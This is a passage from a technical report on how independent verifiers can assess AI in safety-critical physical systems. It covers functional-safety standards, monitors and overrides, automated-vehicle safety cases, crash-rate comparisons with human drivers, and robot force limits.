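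- Does the model give the same answer when the image changes slightly?

These questions are much more specific than anything in NIST's framework. But the report has no test for whether a model belongs in Class II or Class III, and a company will prefer Class II. An IVO should require the company to identify the extra methods it relied on, and then judge whether they are good enough.

### Monitors and overrides

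Engineers can also leave the model as it is and protect people from its mistakes. TR 5469 describes a few ways to do this, which designers can combine.

In one design, a monitor runs alongside the model and switches to a simple backup when it detects a problem. It can check the input, for instance for images unlike any in the training data, or check the output against known limits. The backup may be another controller or just a power cut. The monitor must act early enough for the backup to prevent harm. A truck travelling at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, and it covers another metre if the monitor takes half a second to respond. The truck therefore needs 3 metres in total, and cannot stop in time if a person is only 2.5 metres away when the monitor starts its check.

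The monitor can itself use AI, but then the company has to show that the monitor won't make the same mistakes as the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for cars as the part that engineers verify, on the grounds that it can catch the model's failures and bring the car to a safe state.

In another arrangement, a conventional function keeps the model within fixed limits whatever the model outputs. For the truck, this could be a laser scanner that cuts the power when anything enters a zone in front of the truck. The scanner can support a safety argument in two ways, which require different evidence.

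If the company relies on both the camera and the scanner, the scanner must detect at least 19 of every 20 people the camera misses. Detecting 19 in 20 people overall isn't enough, because the people the camera misses may be unusual in ways that also make them hard for the scanner to detect. For example, the camera may miss someone lying on the floor, who would also be below the scanner's laser beam. The verifier therefore needs tests with the people who are hardest for the camera to detect.

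If the scanner and brakes meet the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on their own, the company doesn't need to claim anything for the camera. This approach is much easier to verify because existing standards cover such stop functions. The verifier must still confirm that the model can't cancel a stop. A simple test is to make the model continuously report a clear path, put a dummy in front of the moving truck, and see whether the truck stops.

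### What ISO and IEC have published so far

Nemko, a certification company, notes that TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no mandatory requirements. ISO and IEC are writing a successor, the TS 22440 series, that will include mandatory requirements. According to the proposal for the series, existing general standards for functional safety don't comprehensively address AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI. BSI says the drafters come from both the AI committee and the functional-safety committee.

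| Document | Status | What it offers a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Classification and design advice, without requirements |
| TS 22440-1 | In development | Requirements |
| TS 22440-2 | In development | Guidance |
| TS 22440-3 | Committee draft; voting closed in April 2026 | Examples of application |

All three parts of TS 22440 cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Companies are to use Part 1 together with the functional-safety standard that applies to their product, so a truck maker would still need IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the series as a committee draft in October 2026. An IVO can't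 yet certify anyone against the series, but it can write its own requirements from TR 5469 and cite IEC 61508 for the failure rates.

### Property damage and industrial plants

IEC 61508 counts damage to property and the environment as harm, so the same arithmetic applies to a ruptured tank. IEC 61511 adapts the approach to process industries such as chemical plants and refineries. Part 3 of that standard (IEC, 2016) includes separate risk-graph methods for environmental damage, for loss of assets, and for functions whose failure causes more than one type of loss.

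Suppose AI software adjusts the temperature of a chemical reactor to increase output, and a conventional pressure switch shuts off the heat if the pressure gets too high. The plant needs the switch once in ten years, and the company accepts a rupture once in 2,000 years. The switch can therefore fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2.

Suppose a rupture also injures somebody one time in four, and the acceptable rate of injury is once in 50,000 years. Ruptures may then happen at most once in 12,500 years, so the switch may fail on at most one demand in 1,250, which is SIL 3. An engineer who considered only the equipment would have chosen a switch that isn't reliable enough to protect the staff. Similarly, a company can reasonably decide how often to risk its own reactor, but an IVO shouldn't let it decide how often to risk other people's property.

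The AI can increase the risk without changing the switch. If the software runs the reactor closer to its pressure limit, the plant might need the switch once a year instead of once in ten years. Even with the better switch, the reactor would then rupture once every 1,250 years on average, ten times as often as before. This is why TR 5469 uses a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. A verifier can easily check for this change by counting how often the switch operated before and after the company installed the AI.

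The most relevant government advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with partners from six other countries. "Operational technology" means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as valves, dams and traffic signals. The guidance tells operators to:

- set thresholds at which the plant switches from AI back to a conventional system;
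- keep a way to return to traditional automation or manual control;
- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved;
- add the AI's new ways of failing to the plant's existing safety procedures.

It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved since December 2025, but better scores on general tests don't show that a model has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours.

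The guidance is voluntary and contains no failure rates. Its worked example is a model that predicts when an industrial generator will break down. The example sets numerical goals for business results, including 25% less downtime, but it only requires false alarms to be "rare" and sets no limit on how many breakdowns the model may miss. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early.

An IVO can supply the missing numbers. CISA does tell operators to compare false alarms with real ones. For example, if a model checks the reactor every minute and raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000, it produces about 53 false alarms a year. If a real emergency happens once in ten years, the staff would see more than 500 false alarms for each real one and would probably stop paying attention to the alarms.

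### Objections to a conventional override

Engineers who want to use AI in safety functions object that a conventional override removes the reason for using AI. TR 5469 accepts that this can happen when the limits are too simple, because the system ends up behaving like the limiter. For example, a truck that must stop whenever anything is within 3 metres can't use even a very capable model to pass people safely in a narrow aisle.

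The loss is often modest because the model can still choose routes, recognize pallets and slow down before anyone reaches the scanner's zone. If the scanner causes 50 unnecessary stops a day at ten seconds each, the truck loses about eight minutes. The designer can reduce the loss further by making the zone smaller at low speeds. More advanced methods from control theory calculate the states from which a conventional controller can still keep the machine safe, and intervene only at the edge of that region. These methods need an accurate model of how the machine moves, and a truck's movement is easier to model than a crowd's.

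In hydrogen refuelling for ships, AI and a conventional override can do different jobs. Flehmig and colleagues built a system that estimates the size of a leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. An independent emergency shutdown still operates if the hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it can burn, about 4% in air. Shutdowns are expensive, so a good forecast could save money without weakening that protection. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers trained and tested the system on data from a rectangular channel. They found no open data from the relevant space on a ship.

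They put their system at level D, but level C seems a better fit because the forecast is supposed to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, which reduces the demand on the safety function. Companies have a reason to claim level D because it allows any class of AI without extra requirements. An IVO should ask what operators do differently because of the AI before accepting that the AI has no effect on safety.

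The more serious objection is that a conventional device sometimes can't detect the hazard at all. A gas sensor can measure hydrogen and a laser scanner can detect a leg, but neither can tell whether a traffic light is red. Even with an excellent laser scanner, the Tallinn robot could still have rolled onto the crossing. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may not handle images reliably, and TR 5469 says that supervision isn't feasible for some highly complex decisions.

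In such cases the operator can try to turn the hazard into something that simple equipment can detect. A city could have its traffic lights broadcast their state by radio, or the operator could program the robot's map to exclude the crossing, much as Starship did after the accident. A person could also approve each crossing remotely. For the fleet in the earlier example, with 20,000 crossings a day, 15 seconds per approval would take 83 hours of staff time daily, which might well remove the benefit of using robots. People also make mistakes, as in an example from TR 5469 where a driver takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully, not realizing that there is black ice on the road.

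If none of these options is practical, the model has to meet the target by itself. The delivery robot's model would have to recognize red lights well enough that the robot enters on red no more than once in a million crossings. The IVO would then have to rely on tests of the model and records from the street, and the certificate should state that the robot has no independent override for this hazard.

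## Automated vehicles: safety cases and comparison with human drivers

A driverless car has the same problem as the delivery robot, but to a much greater degree, because no simple device can tell whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Developers and regulators instead rely on two kinds of evidence. Before the car carries passengers, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a stated use. Once a fleet is on the road, researchers can compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

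### Five standards and one pedestrian

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h at night when a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out 20 metres ahead. If the car brakes hard after half a second, it stops with more than 5 metres to spare. If it brakes a second later, it hits the pedestrian at over 30 km/h. Several standards address possible causes of such a delay.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that loses power or a brake controller that crashes. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, people's exposure to it and how easily someone could still avoid the harm. They then assign it one of four automotive safety integrity levels. The committee had human drivers in mind, so an assessor should check that a robotaxi's developer hasn't assumed a driver could step in.

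An automated car may hit a pedestrian even though nothing has broken. For example, oncoming headlights might wash out the camera image, so the software takes an extra second to recognize a person. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) distinguishes from system failures. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the ones they know about, and drive or simulate enough to find others. The developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

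ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the vehicle's AI components. A model might miss a pedestrian, for example, because its training data contained few people in dark clothing, or because the staff who labelled the data marked pedestrians only once they were fully in the road. The developer has to set safety requirements for the model and show how the data and tests support them. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs, so its contents may still change.

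ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system. Even a perfect pedestrian detector can't prevent a collision if the car is passing parked vans too fast to stop for someone who steps out between them. An assessor using this document would therefore check how the car chooses its speed, what it does when a sensor gets dirty, and how it ends a trip safely.

UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL, covers the safety case. Developers can use their work under the ISO documents as evidence, but they have to explain why the evidence as a whole shows that the car is safe enough.

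### How a safety case works

For the pedestrian at night, part of a safety case might look like this (all figures are invented):

1. **Claim.** On its approved routes at night, the robotaxi injures a pedestrian who steps out in front of it no more than once in 5 million miles.
2. **Argument.** The car slows down where parked vehicles could hide someone, recognizes people in time and brakes hard enough.
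3. **Evidence.** The developer has results from track tests with dummies, simulations and supervised driving on public roads.
4. **Assumption.** Someone steps out at close range no more than once in 10,000 miles.
5. **Field indicator.** The developer counts how often the car recognizes a pedestrian more than a second late.

If the company claims at most one injury per 5 million miles and assumes that people will step out in front of the car 500 times over that distance, its evidence must show that the car injures at most one in 500 of them. The company must revisit the assumption if it expands into a nightlife district, where people step out more often.

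Field indicators can reveal a false assumption before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the safety case allows one late recognition per 100,000 miles, and the fleet drives 2 million miles a month at night. The company should see about 20 late recognitions in a month of night driving. If it sees 45, the safety case no longer holds, even if no one has been injured.

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues note that people often don't explain how an indicator contributes to safety. An indicator can also miss the worst failures. If the car's own software counts how often it recognizes pedestrians late, it won't count a pedestrian it never recognized. Ratiu and colleagues propose a second set of indicators to monitor whether the first set works as expected. For example, staff could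 review a random sample of raw video and compare it with the software's count.

### What an independent assessor checks

UL 4600 contains long lists of topics, called prompts, for the safety case to address. Some are mandatory, while the developer can depart from others if it explains why. An assessor can start by checking that the developer has covered the prompts and that its reasons for any omissions make sense.

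The assessor should next check the evidence for individual claims. Suppose the developer supports the claim about pedestrians with 100 track tests in which the car never hit the dummy. A car that hits the dummy in 1% of tests, five times the allowed rate, would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100. The assessor should therefore ask for more tests or a less ambitious claim. For the perception system, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a voting draft of UL 4600 required at least the rates at which the system misses real objects and detects ones that don't exist.

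The assessor also has to check that the assumptions match the operating conditions and that someone at the company has the authority to restrict the fleet when an indicator exceeds its limit. The assessor should then add up the risks, which UL 4600 highly recommends. If a car has 200 hazards and each injures someone once in 100 million miles, each one looks negligible, but together they injure someone every 500,000 miles.

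However, UL 4600 has no pass mark for safety. It defines a safe vehicle as one whose remaining risk is acceptable according to the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this leaves the developer to decide what "safe" means. As with NIST's framework, an IVO should set the limit instead. The IVO would write the top-level claim, including a maximum injury rate, and the developer would argue that the car meets it.

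### Persuasive documents and weak evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that a well-written one can hide weak evidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had also left more than 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

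Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that confirmation bias makes this a general problem, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose recording every serious doubt about an argument, along with the evidence that resolved it. A safety case with no recorded doubts should make an assessor suspicious.

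These safeguards don't help much if the assessor sees only the argument. California now requires a safety case for driverless cars, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that developers need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". That's understandable for a department that has limited staff and can request more information. But an IVO should choose some claims itself, without notice, and ask for the raw data behind them.

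A fixed list of tests would avoid some of this trouble, but it would miss any hazard its writers hadn't thought of. A safety case at least requires the developer to explain why its tests are sufficient, and an assessor can challenge that explanation.

### What the standards would have caught in the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

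ISO 26262 probably wouldn't have prevented the dragging, because a broken part didn't cause it. ISO 21448 is a better fit, since the car did something dangerous while working as designed. But it would have helped only if Cruise's engineers had considered that someone might be under the car. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they might also have asked whether the training data included people lying on the ground or only partly visible. Exponent found that one of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't recognize what they were.

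An assessor using UL 4600 could have challenged the assumption that pulling over after a collision is safe. The resulting criterion is fairly easy to write: if the car may have hit a person, it must not move until a human has confirmed that nobody is underneath. A tester could place a dummy partly under the car and see whether the car moves. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after similar crashes.

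None of these documents would have dealt with the driver who hit the woman first, or guaranteed that Cruise gave regulators a full account. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. An audit of how the company investigates and reports crashes would have been more relevant to that reporting failure than a product test.

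### The level of safety that the law requires

An IVO writing the top-level claim can start with the level of safety set by law. The main rules differ in precision and in how close they are to taking effect.

| Rules | Required level of safety | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Adopted on 24 June 2026, with entry into force expected in early 2027 |
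| Britain's statement of safety principles | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers | Draft; consultation closed on 9 September 2026 |
| US federal rules | No standard yet for driving ability | Regulator preparing to ask for public comment |
| California's regulations | No unreasonable risk | Adopted on 28 April 2026, with some provisions phased in |

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its regulation on fully autonomous cars, buses and trucks in June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system. They must also have that system audited and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on these measures and on monitoring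 after approval than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. An IVO could therefore borrow the regulation's structure but would have to add numerical pass/fail criteria.

The forum prepared a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use a different UN agreement, including the United States. It has no explicit performance metrics either, and takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

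Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, including that vehicles should obey traffic laws, respond to hazards proactively, interact safely with emergency services and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The last principle matters because a fleet could reduce injuries overall while hurting more cyclists. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full British framework should be ready by late 2027.

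A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the consultation found no clear definition of "careful and competent", so the department plans to judge vehicles by their behaviour. It points to the Dutch vehicle authority's more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

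The Department for Transport considered setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, some local crash records are unreliable, and crash data arrive only after the government has authorized the vehicle. These are good reasons not to require proof from British roads before authorization, but weaker reasons for having no target at all. The government could still set a target, accept indirect evidence at first, and check whether vehicles meet it as the fleet grows.

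American law takes nearly the opposite approach. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must be objective. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether their vehicles pass, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A requirement to drive like a careful human would be hard to fit into that system. NHTSA therefore plans to identify specific driving abilities and a test for each, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends.

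That work is at an early stage. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the national strategy published on 3 September 2026 creates no binding obligations, and that NHTSA was still developing the notice that would begin the process. The agency had planned to publish the notice in October. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, a separate proposal from January 2025, would create a voluntary federal program. Applicants would need independent assessments of their safety processes, according to NTEA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. The program could therefore create work for organizations similar to IVOs.

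Congress might also change the states' role. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced on 10 February 2026, would override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft required a safety case but let manufacturers certify it themselves. In May, another House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks and buses that cross state lines. In June, Holland & Knight wrote that it was uncertain whether Congress would agree on broader legislation. Any state that plans to license IVOs for driverless cars should follow these bills.

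For now, California has the most detailed American rules. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to operate commercially. Each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy one. California DMV's January 2026 draft of *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover functional safety, hazards that arise without a fault, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations, largely the same way the ISO standards divide the work. The department may consult outside experts when reviewing the case.

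Under the draft, the safety case must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, which doesn't give an assessor a number to check. The department chose not to require a particular standard because several recognized approaches exist. An IVO that verifies a car under these rules would therefore still need its own limit on risk, and human crash rates are the obvious basis for it.

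### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Most of the published evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its researchers count the crashes in reports that companies must file with NHTSA and divide by the miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. They compare this rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same cities. The table includes two of their peer-reviewed studies and an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re.

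| Miles and outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million: crashes with a reported injury | 0.6 | 2.8 | 80% | 50% to 95% |
| 7.1 million: police-reported crashes | 2.1 | 4.7 | 55% | 25% to 75% |
| 56.7 million: injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections | – | – | 96% | 87% to 99% |
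| 25.3 million: property-damage claims | 0.36 | 3.1 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| 25.3 million: bodily-injury claims | 0.08 | 1.0 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The interval for intersections comes from the study. The others come from simple calculations that treat crashes and claims as random counts and ignore uncertainty in the rate for human drivers, so the real intervals should be somewhat wider. Even so, Waymo's lower injury rates are very unlikely to be due to luck.

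In the 56.7-million-mile study, which runs to January 2025, none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. The Department for Transport cites the study's estimates that Waymo had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% estimate is less certain than it looks. For example, if a fleet has two serious crashes when human drivers would have had 13, the reduction is 85%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 98%.

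California's 50,000 test miles can expose obvious faults, but they are too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. By the same benchmark of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, an average human driver has an 87% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. A car that was five times as dangerous would still have a 50% chance.

### Disputes over the comparison group

Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, while the UN and British rules require automated vehicles to drive as well as a careful driver. Suppose that careless or impaired driving accounts for half of the 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, so that careful drivers have 1.4. Waymo's rate of 0.6 would then be 57% lower instead of 80%. Britain's draft principles require any comparison to use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Nobody collects crash rates for such drivers, so researchers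 have to model those rates.

In 2022, Waymo simulated real fatal crashes to compare its software with a model of a driver who is always attentive and sober. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and the software avoided 75%. This comparison is closer to what the law requires than one with average drivers, and the software's advantage is much smaller. The result depends on Waymo's own simulation and its assumptions about how quickly an attentive person reacts.

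How to compare minor crashes is also disputed, because robotaxi companies have to report many small collisions that human drivers would never report to the police. Researchers can adjust the human figures upward, but the comparison then depends partly on that adjustment. Injury crashes are a more reliable basis for comparison because people report them more consistently, although some still go unreported.

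The comparison group should also drive on similar roads. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledged how difficult it is to find human data for the same operating conditions. Chen and Shladover (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as one of their comparison groups, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Uber drivers are a sensible comparison for a robotaxi because they do the same work on the same streets.

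Some studies do without mileage data by comparing only vehicles that crashed. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. They found that the automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn, at dusk and when turning. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also compares crash types without using mileage, and states that this method cannot measure crash rates. If a car avoids most rear-end crashes, for example, turning crashes will make up a larger share of its total even if it turns as safely as a human driver. An IVO can use these studies to decide which situations to test, but not whether a fleet is safe enough.

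Waymo's results also can't support a certificate for another company's cars. For the American industry, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 reported crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage, but estimates that the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The decline is encouraging, but the mileage is a rough estimate based on Waymo's market share, and the figures have no matching benchmark for human drivers.

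### What insurance claims add

Crash reports usually record whether somebody was hurt, but they are a poor measure of property damage. Insurance claims measure it more directly because owners of damaged property have a financial reason to file them. In the 25.3-million-mile study, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, after adjusting for the areas where they drove.

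New cars with automatic braking crash less often than old ones, so the researchers also compared Waymo with recent models. The reductions were almost unchanged, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. This makes it unlikely that Waymo did better only because its cars were newer.

These figures cover third-party liability claims, which people make when they think the other side was at fault. A robotaxi that brakes suddenly and gets hit from behind might not generate a claim, even if a human driver would have avoided the crash. The figures also count claims without showing the cost of each one, and injury claims can take years to settle. An IVO should therefore ask for both crash reports and claims. It should also ask whether the company paid anyone directly, since those payments may not appear in an insurer's records.

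A fleet can have a low average injury rate and still handle a particular hazard badly. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. Claims Journal reported in July that the company had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also reported that the cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Children step out from behind school buses so rarely that these failures might not affect the injury rate for years. An IVO that set only an overall limit could have passed the fleet, but a simple test with a parked school bus might have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

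## Robots and household machines: force limits and safeguards

A laboratory can test a robot arm without waiting for accident statistics by driving it into a sensor and comparing the measured force with the published limit for the part of the body the arm might hit. Few benchmarks for AI products come this close to a pass-or-fail criterion for physical injury. But the limits only cover moving parts touching a person, and a home robot can also do a lot of harm without hitting anyone.

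### Limits on force and pressure

Factories traditionally keep robots behind fences. Some now let people work beside a robot that limits its own speed and force, so that a collision shouldn't injure anyone. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification ISO published in 2016, sets limits for such collisions. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the same limits for 29 points on the body. The table shows some of them. Clamping means that the robot traps the body part, and impact means a brief bump from which the person can recoil.

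| Body region | Pressure limit, clamping (N/cm²) | Force limit, clamping (N) | Force limit, impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | None given |
| Chest | 120 to 170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Hands and fingers | 190 to 300 | 140 | 280 |
| Lower legs | 210 to 220 | 130 | 260 |

A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. The robot has to stay within both the force and pressure limits, because a sharp edge can cause high pressure with little force, and a padded arm can injure deeper tissue with little pressure. The face and skull have no separate impact limit. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head.

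These limits do well on Virginia's four-part test. They supply a metric, a target and a method of measurement, and DGUV adds a protocol of yearly inspections. They are weakest on acceptable risk, because they restrict how hard a robot may hit someone but not how often. A robot that bumped a worker's chest at 270 N fifty times a day would stay within the force limit, although DGUV advises keeping contact to a minimum.

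### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

A programmer sets the robot's speed, so the force limit has to become a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the derivation. The model has two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them for the flesh. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, at which moment both masses move at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then is in the spring, which gives:

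v = F / √(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Here v is the maximum speed at impact, F the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_R the robot's effective mass and m_H that of the body part. The chest values below appear in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). The robot is hypothetical, with moving parts that weigh 20 kg and a 5 kg load.

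1. **Force.** The clamping limit for the chest is 140 N. Doubling it for a brief impact gives 280 N.
2. **Stiffness.** The chest needs 25 N for each millimetre of compression, or 25,000 N per metre. It can therefore absorb about 1.6 joules before the force reaches 280 N.
3. **Robot's mass.** The specification's rule is half the moving parts plus the load, which is 15 kg.
4. **Combined mass.** The chest counts as 40 kg, so μ is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kg.
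5. **Speed.** 280 / √(25,000 × 10.9) is about 0.54 metres per second, less than half of walking pace.

This is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, so if the worker leans towards the arm at 0.3 metres per second, the arm may move at no more than 0.24 metres per second.

The permitted speed depends on what the robot is holding as well as on the arm. Suppose it holds a part with an edge that touches half a square centimetre of a person's breastbone, where the impact pressure limit is 240 N/cm². If the pressure is even, the edge can press with at most 120 N, and the permitted speed drops to 0.23 metres per second.

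The answer also depends on how the assessor reads the specification. If the worker has a wall behind them, the chest can't recoil, and Zanella and colleagues recommend using the robot's mass alone. The permitted speed is then 0.46 metres per second with the impact limit and 0.23 with the clamping limit. It isn't obvious which limit applies to a short blow against a trapped body part, and *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper about the specification, sets out four interpretations. The rule for the robot's mass is also rough. Zanella and colleagues report that it is often too cautious but in some arm positions understates the mass and permits an unsafe speed. An IVO should therefore specify the interpretation as well as the limit, and ask for a measurement.

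### How a laboratory measures a collision

The measuring device has a force sensor, a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part, a pad that imitates the skin, and a way to record pressure. Under DGUV's method, the tester fixes the device where the risk assessment predicts contact, runs the robot into it, and samples the signal at least 1,000 times a second. For an impact, the tester compares the highest reading with the limit. For clamping, the tester checks the sustained force as well as any initial peak.

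A fixed measuring device can't recoil as a person would, so it registers a higher force. At 0.54 metres per second, the robot in the example would exert about 328 N on the device, while the formula predicts 280 N on a person who is free to move. The device's spring may also be stiffer than the body part it represents. IFA, the accident insurers' research institute, publishes a table for converting such readings. The laboratory should report which spring it used and whether it converted the results.

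DGUV doesn't let the tester rely on any speed or force limit that isn't a safety function, a rule that is especially useful for AI. If a camera model slows the arm when it detects a person, but nobody has shown that the model is reliable enough to count as a safety function, the tester has to switch the model off or assume the worst case before measuring.

### The pain studies behind the limits

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a device against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The published limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below it. This limit is defensible because pain normally begins well before injury, but certifiers shouldn't promise that contact will be painless.

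The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's researchers estimated them from 180 publications, aiming to prevent even minor injuries. They based the doubling of the limits for brief impacts on two other publications. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes the limits for impacts and blunt contact as preliminary, and says the pressure limits apply only when a fairly sharp part clamps the body. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device and calculated new limits for all 29 points on the body.

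ISO nevertheless kept the old limits unchanged when it revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. They are now in Annex M of Part 2, which is "informative", meaning it gives guidance, not requirements. An IVO that wants the 280 N chest limit to be binding should therefore write it into its own scheme instead of just citing the standard.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO (2025), an assessor can verify as collaborative only the application, which includes the tool, the workpiece and the task. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots gave the example of a weak, force-limited robot handling a knife. A certificate for the arm alone would provide little evidence that this job is safe.

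### Risk assessment and performance levels

Before applying force limits, someone has to work out who might touch which parts of the machine. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, sets the procedure. The designer defines the machine's limits (its uses, users, space and lifetime), identifies the hazards, estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer reduces it in the order given in Guide 51. For the arm in the example, that might mean rounding the edge first, then adding a scanner, then putting up a sign.

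If the protection depends on a control system, ISO 13849 covers how reliable that system has to be. The designer uses a risk graph, as in IEC 61508, to find the required performance level (PL), from "a" to "e". A hazard needs PL d if it could cause serious injury and people are often exposed to it but can usually avoid it. PL d allows the same failure rates as SIL 2, at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

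DGUV asks for PL d, with a category 3 design, for the functions that limit a collaborative robot's force, speed and position. Category 3 means a single fault doesn't disable the protection. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a lower class of robots that usually need only PL b, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy. PL b allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so an assessor should check that a robot belongs in the lower class.

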